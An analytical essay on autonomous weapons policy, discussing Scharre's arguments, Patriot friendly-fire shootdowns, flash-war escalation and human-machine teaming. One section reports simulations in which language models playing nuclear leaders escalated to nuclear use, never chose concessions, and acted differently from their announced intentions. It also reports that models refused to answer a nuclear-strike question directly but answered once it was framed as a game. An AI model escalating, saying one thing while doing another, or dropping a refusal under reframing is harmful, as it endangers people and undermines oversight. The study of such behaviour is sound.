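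Crootof agrees. Weapons must not be indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, but she sees no reason why autonomous weapons as a class should fail either test. An autonomous radio jammer, for example, would raise few concerns. She suggests that a weapon too indiscriminate for use on Earth might be lawful in space.

Scharre then supposes that engineers could automate the choice of targets safely and effectively. He writes that whether to do so would be a question of command responsibility and professional ethics, and "not principally a legal matter". Expertise in applying force is the core of the military profession, and autonomous weapons transfer part of that judgement to the engineers and testers who set the target criteria in advance. An officer could therefore have good reason to refuse a weapon that lawyers had cleared.

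The Pentagon's rule requires commanders to take appropriate care but doesn't establish who is responsible for a failure. Scharre raises the question without resolving it. Crootof expects states to bear responsibility for wrongful acts involving their weapons. The individual to blame may be the operator, the programmer or the manufacturer, and she would leave national law to sort this out first. Suppose a commander takes every reasonable precaution and the weapon still destroys an airport's civilian radar. The state may owe compensation although nobody has committed a crime, and the Pentagon's rule wouldn't help because nobody was careless.

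### The case for binding law

The last step of Scharre's argument is the weakest. The absence of a law against a weapon doesn't make its use chiefly a matter for soldiers, because governments can change the law. His own chapter mentions the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states have restricted incendiary weapons and banned blinding lasers rather than leave their use to soldiers' professional ethics. Civilians may also die in attacks with autonomous weapons, and they have no voice in a profession's internal debates. Crootof adds that police may use such weapons too, where human rights law applies and military ethics has no special authority.

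Scharre's worries about competition also weaken his argument. He describes a "ruthlessly competitive environment" in which one side's automation threatens the other. Officers who refuse a weapon on ethical grounds can't be sure their rivals will do the same. According to the Congressional Research Service, some American defence leaders have said that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. A treaty can't guarantee restraint, but it gives each side more reason to expect restraint from the other than professional ethics does.

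The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules since 2021. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict, and to limit where, when and against which targets militaries may use the rest. The Stop Killer Robots campaign also wants a treaty. Many campaigners doubt that software can tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Better software, or planning of the kind Roorda describes, might meet that concern, but not their other objection, that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a person even if it could do so accurately. Military officers have no more authority than anyone else to settle that moral question.

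In 2015 the case for delaying a binding ban was reasonable. Scharre and Horowitz thought demanding one before understanding the weapons was "putting the cart before the horse". Crootof preferred codes of conduct, which experts can revise more easily than a treaty. A decade later, the case for delay is harder to make, since governments have had time to agree on terms and the technology has continued to develop.

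Scharre has moved towards international limits. In *Army of None* he compares a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a narrower ban on those that target people, non-binding "rules of the road" and a general principle about human judgement in war. He thought a complete ban was unlikely to succeed but the narrower one had better prospects, because militaries have less need for autonomous weapons that target people. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 he still favoured limited rules over a sweeping ban.

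On 21 November 2026, 128 states meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They met under the same convention that had banned blinding lasers, and left open whether the new instrument will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

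Before the meeting, Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", ABC News reported. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement or hold out for a definition that leaves its own weapons untouched.

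## Speed, escalation and the work left to humans

Many countries have supervised defences, which fire by themselves while a person watches, because when a missile is seconds away from a ship, nobody has time to approve the shot that would stop it. Scharre writes that militaries had kept these weapons within narrow limits, but that the same need for speed could also push automation into decisions where a mistake would start or widen a war.

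### Defences that fire by themselves

Scharre and Horowitz list the main systems. Phalanx, a last-ditch defence for ships, entered service in 1980, and 25 navies had it by 2015. Aegis, a larger system for warships, dates from 1983. Russia's Arena and Israel's Trophy protect ground vehicles from rockets and missiles. The 30 countries they name as having or developing such systems include the United States, Russia and China, but also Chile, Kuwait and New Zealand.

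The chapter describes three limits on the use of these systems. Forces used them only for the immediate defence of bases and vehicles with people in them. Operators watched them in real time and could stop them. They were also on the same ship or base, so they could disable the hardware by hand if the software stopped responding to commands or an enemy had hacked it. Scharre and Horowitz add that the systems fire at objects rather than people. A South Korean sentry robot may have been an exception, but sources disagreed about whether it could shoot without a person's approval.

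Scharre and Horowitz also concede that an operator may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot and only able to stop the next one. This kind of supervision can cut an accident short, but it can't be relied on to prevent one.

### The Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts.

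The first was a British Tornado, on 24 March. Scharre reconstructs the case in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The Patriot misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the plane as friendly failed, a weakness that training exercises had already exposed. The Patriot needed human approval to fire, and the operator accepted its identification and approved the shot.

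Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone would double-check before any shot. On 2 April a Patriot system registered an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of radar interference. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order was effectively a command to fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

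In the first 30 days of the war, Patriots faced nine ballistic missile attacks while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Patriots mistakenly fired on friendly aircraft twice, or about once per 20,000 sorties. But American Patriots engaged only 11 targets in the whole war, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of them, as Hawley calculates in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. A weapon that must pick out rare attacks among many friendly aircraft needs an error rate far lower than most machines or people achieve.

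Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned about its automatic mode in 1992. He thinks people are bad at supervising machines. They have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, then understand a confusing situation within seconds. A general asked him how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley calls the result a "dangerous middle ground", in which the machine is too unreliable to leave alone but the person isn't ready to take over. This makes the phrase "human in the loop" less reassuring, since the operator who approved the shot at the Tornado was in the loop but added almost nothing to the machine's assessment.

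Others put more weight on institutions. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdowns to the way the military buys and develops software, so some of the fault arose before the crews were involved. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show that organisations can use similar technology very differently. If institutions are part of the problem, better training and design should help. The Army changed both after 2003, but Hawley reports that operational tests still produced similar incidents, particularly in unscripted situations.

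Scharre reads the same history more favourably. People noticed the errors and stopped the Patriots, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept repeating the Tornado mistake until it ran out of missiles. That is a good argument for keeping someone able to intervene, but the interventions also caused problems. The standby rule contributed to the second shootdown. The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing without its specific permission. This effectively took them out of the fight, according to Hawley, but luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

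Friendly fire remains a problem. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American cruiser shot down a Navy fighter in December 2024. Early reports differed on whether a Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter jet shot down the F-15Es, according to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). If a pilot fired, the case is weak evidence about automated defence.

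### How a flash war could start

Scharre begins his argument about escalation by granting that a fast enough automated decision can beat a better human one. Each side therefore has reason to fear the other's automation, even without knowing much about it. In the UN speech that CNAS (2015) published, he observed that no country had said it was building autonomous weapons, but that fear of being left behind might be enough to make countries race to build them. Once both sides have automated, their systems meet in a crisis without having been tested together, because rivals don't share their algorithms.

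Suppose two navies keep armed robot boats near a disputed reef. Each navy lets its boats return fire and call on nearby boats for help. One boat mistakes a flare for gunfire and shoots at a boat from the other navy, which shoots back, and both call for help. Within a minute twenty boats are fighting, although every rule was defensible and neither government wanted a battle. Scharre calls this kind of fighting a "flash war".

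A small incident in Iraq followed part of this pattern. The day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, and commanders could sort it out because both were on the same side, whereas enemies have no common commander to step in.

Scharre takes the name from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators found that an automated program had completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally take several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices collapsed. That explanation was soon disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance that contributed to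 the crash. Both accounts fit Scharre's argument, since an enemy could also provoke automated weapons deliberately.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to stopping the process. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price moves too quickly, and on one day in August 2015 these tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre points out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have nothing similar. War is also more dangerous because some of its losses, such as a sunk ship, are permanent, while a market can recover.

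The comparison with stock trading is weaker in another respect. Trading programs already have permission to buy and sell, whereas a ship's gun that may only fire at incoming missiles can't attack the country that launched them. For a battle to escalate on its own, machines need permission to attack the other side's forces and to bring in units that weren't involved. Governments can withhold that permission while still automating their defences. Distance also slows physical weapons, but it helps little in cyberspace, where Scharre thought the danger was greatest. A flash war is therefore possible, but only if governments delegate much more to machines than most had in 2015.

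### Time to think

The chapter's remedy comes from the Cold War. When a country's nuclear weapons are vulnerable, its enemy has a reason to strike first, and the country has a reason to fire before it loses them. Strategists called this "fragile stability". They responded by making sure that enough weapons would survive an attack to allow retaliation, so neither side gained much by hurrying. Scharre wants modern forces to be able to withstand a sudden attack too, which would give leaders time to understand a crisis. He also wants people to make the decisions that could escalate a crisis, about troop movements as well as attacks.

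This remedy is attractive because a country can adopt it alone. A military that can survive the first minute doesn't need its rival to promise to go slowly. But surviving is harder with conventional forces. A few remaining nuclear missiles can deter an enemy, while an air force that loses half its aircraft in an hour may have lost the war. The large numbers of cheap vehicles that Scharre wants for other reasons would help, because an enemy can't destroy them all at once.

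Scharre's best example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would never consist of only five, so he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. An automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. But much also depended on Petrov himself, since Soviet rules required him to report the attack and another officer might have obeyed.

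### Simulated crises

Nobody has observed a flash war, so recent evidence on machine escalation comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was an accident.

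Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident worsened an already extreme choice.

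Those two accidents resemble the middle of Scharre's argument, in which neither side intends the final step and the opponent can't tell that it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time to think, so the result concerns the prospect of losing rather than the speed of machines. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

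The games can't show how often real systems would escalate, because Payne set the accident rate and wrote the options, no people played for comparison, and newer models have since replaced the three tested. In an earlier experiment that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models were more aggressive.

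How much an AI system escalates also depends on the model it uses. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 14-day simulated crisis among eight AI-run nations in which all the models escalated at first. But in other tests it describes, a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Wording can even determine whether a model answers at all. When *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) asked models directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several refused to answer, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's behavior in such a game may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a real government. These experiments are a good reason to keep language models away from escalatory decisions until people understand the models better, but they are weak evidence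 about robot boats, which would run different software under much narrower rules.

### How brittle machines are now

Scharre argues for keeping people involved because machines, though fast and precise, are "brittle". They can beat people at a narrow task but fail badly when conditions change, whereas people are slower but adapt. He allowed for one exception, a major advance in computing methods such as neural networks. That advance has happened, and today's models handle a range of tasks that no machine could in 2015.

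AI systems are still brittle, though less obviously so. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers but kept entering closed freeway lanes. A change of conditions can also alter a language model's behaviour without making it play worse. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models because it played cautiously, but it played ruthlessly in games with deadlines and won 75% of them. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another, so testers need to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

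Both examples should worry weapons buyers, although neither involves a weapon. A machine can do well in ordinary tests and still behave badly in conditions the testers left out.

People can be brittle too. Hawley applies the term to Patriot crews who had trained through rote drills and struggled with anything unfamiliar. Adding a human operator helps only if that person has practised handling unusual cases.

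### What chess shows about teaming

Scharre's model for combining people and machines is "advanced" or "centaur" chess, in which a person plays with a computer's help. Garry Kasparov introduced it in 1998, after two matches against IBM's Deep Blue. He won the 1996 match despite losing its first game, and lost the 1997 rematch. The chapter wrongly describes both as defeats. Breaking Defense recounted in 2015 how two amateurs with three ordinary PCs had won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. According to Scharre's *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work made human–machine teaming a centrepiece of Pentagon strategy that year.

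Scharre warns in a footnote that people might not always add value to a human-computer chess team. They now add very little, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and a player who overrules one usually picks a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly every game ends in a draw.

Research on other tasks is also discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved on the better partner's results when that partner was the person, but worsened them when it was the machine. Teams also did worse on decisions than on creative work such as writing. A likely reason is that a person has to know when to overrule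 the machine, which is hardest when the machine is usually right. The Patriot operator who accepted the false identification of the Tornado had this problem.

Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS makes a better argument than the one from chess. It separates three jobs a person may do when using a weapon: making the weapon work, judging whether an attack is right, and stopping the weapon if something goes wrong. Machines may take over the first job and do it better, but a person can still be useful in the other two without being more accurate on average. C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells, divides the work this way. Software tracks the incoming shell and blocks fire near friendly aircraft, while a person checks the target and presses a button to authorise the shot.

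During the Kosovo war in 1999, one American crew did all three jobs while steering a bomb by its camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. He needed about nine seconds to recognise the mistake and act on it.

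### When there isn't time for a team

Scharre's NATO chapter recommends teaming people with machines and warns about competition in speed, but doesn't quite connect the two. They conflict because a person needs time to contribute to the team, and competition in speed removes it. Scharre makes the connection in a footnote on chess in his 2016 report. When players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, he writes, a person adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. He compares this to defence against a barrage of missiles, and expects that people will need more time to be useful as computers improve.

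Scharre proposes fitting the human role to the time available. If there are seconds to spare, a person should approve each target, which often has little downside because the weapon steers itself anyway. Otherwise, the person should supervise and be able to switch the system off. In *Army of None*, Scharre devotes a whole part of the book to flash wars and a later chapter, "Centaur Warfighters", to teaming. He names speed and lost communications as the limits of teaming. He is more candid there than in the 2015 chapter, but these limits mean teaming is least available in the fast exchanges that worried him most.

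Sparrow and Henschke go further in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). A centaur has a human head on an animal's body, and a minotaur has the reverse. They expect AI to direct teams of human soldiers in important kinds of fighting. One reason, according to Modern War Institute's *NeoCentaur*, is that AI is progressing faster at the mental work of war than at replacing the human body. A commander could formally be in charge of such a team and still follow the software's advice every time, because checking it would take too long.

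People have more room to use their judgement in planning. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies Scharre's idea to senior staffs, who can question a machine's proposal before acting on it. They can also decide in advance what the fast systems may shoot at, where, and when they must stop. When a weapon reacts in under a second, people exercise most of their judgement over its use by setting these limits.
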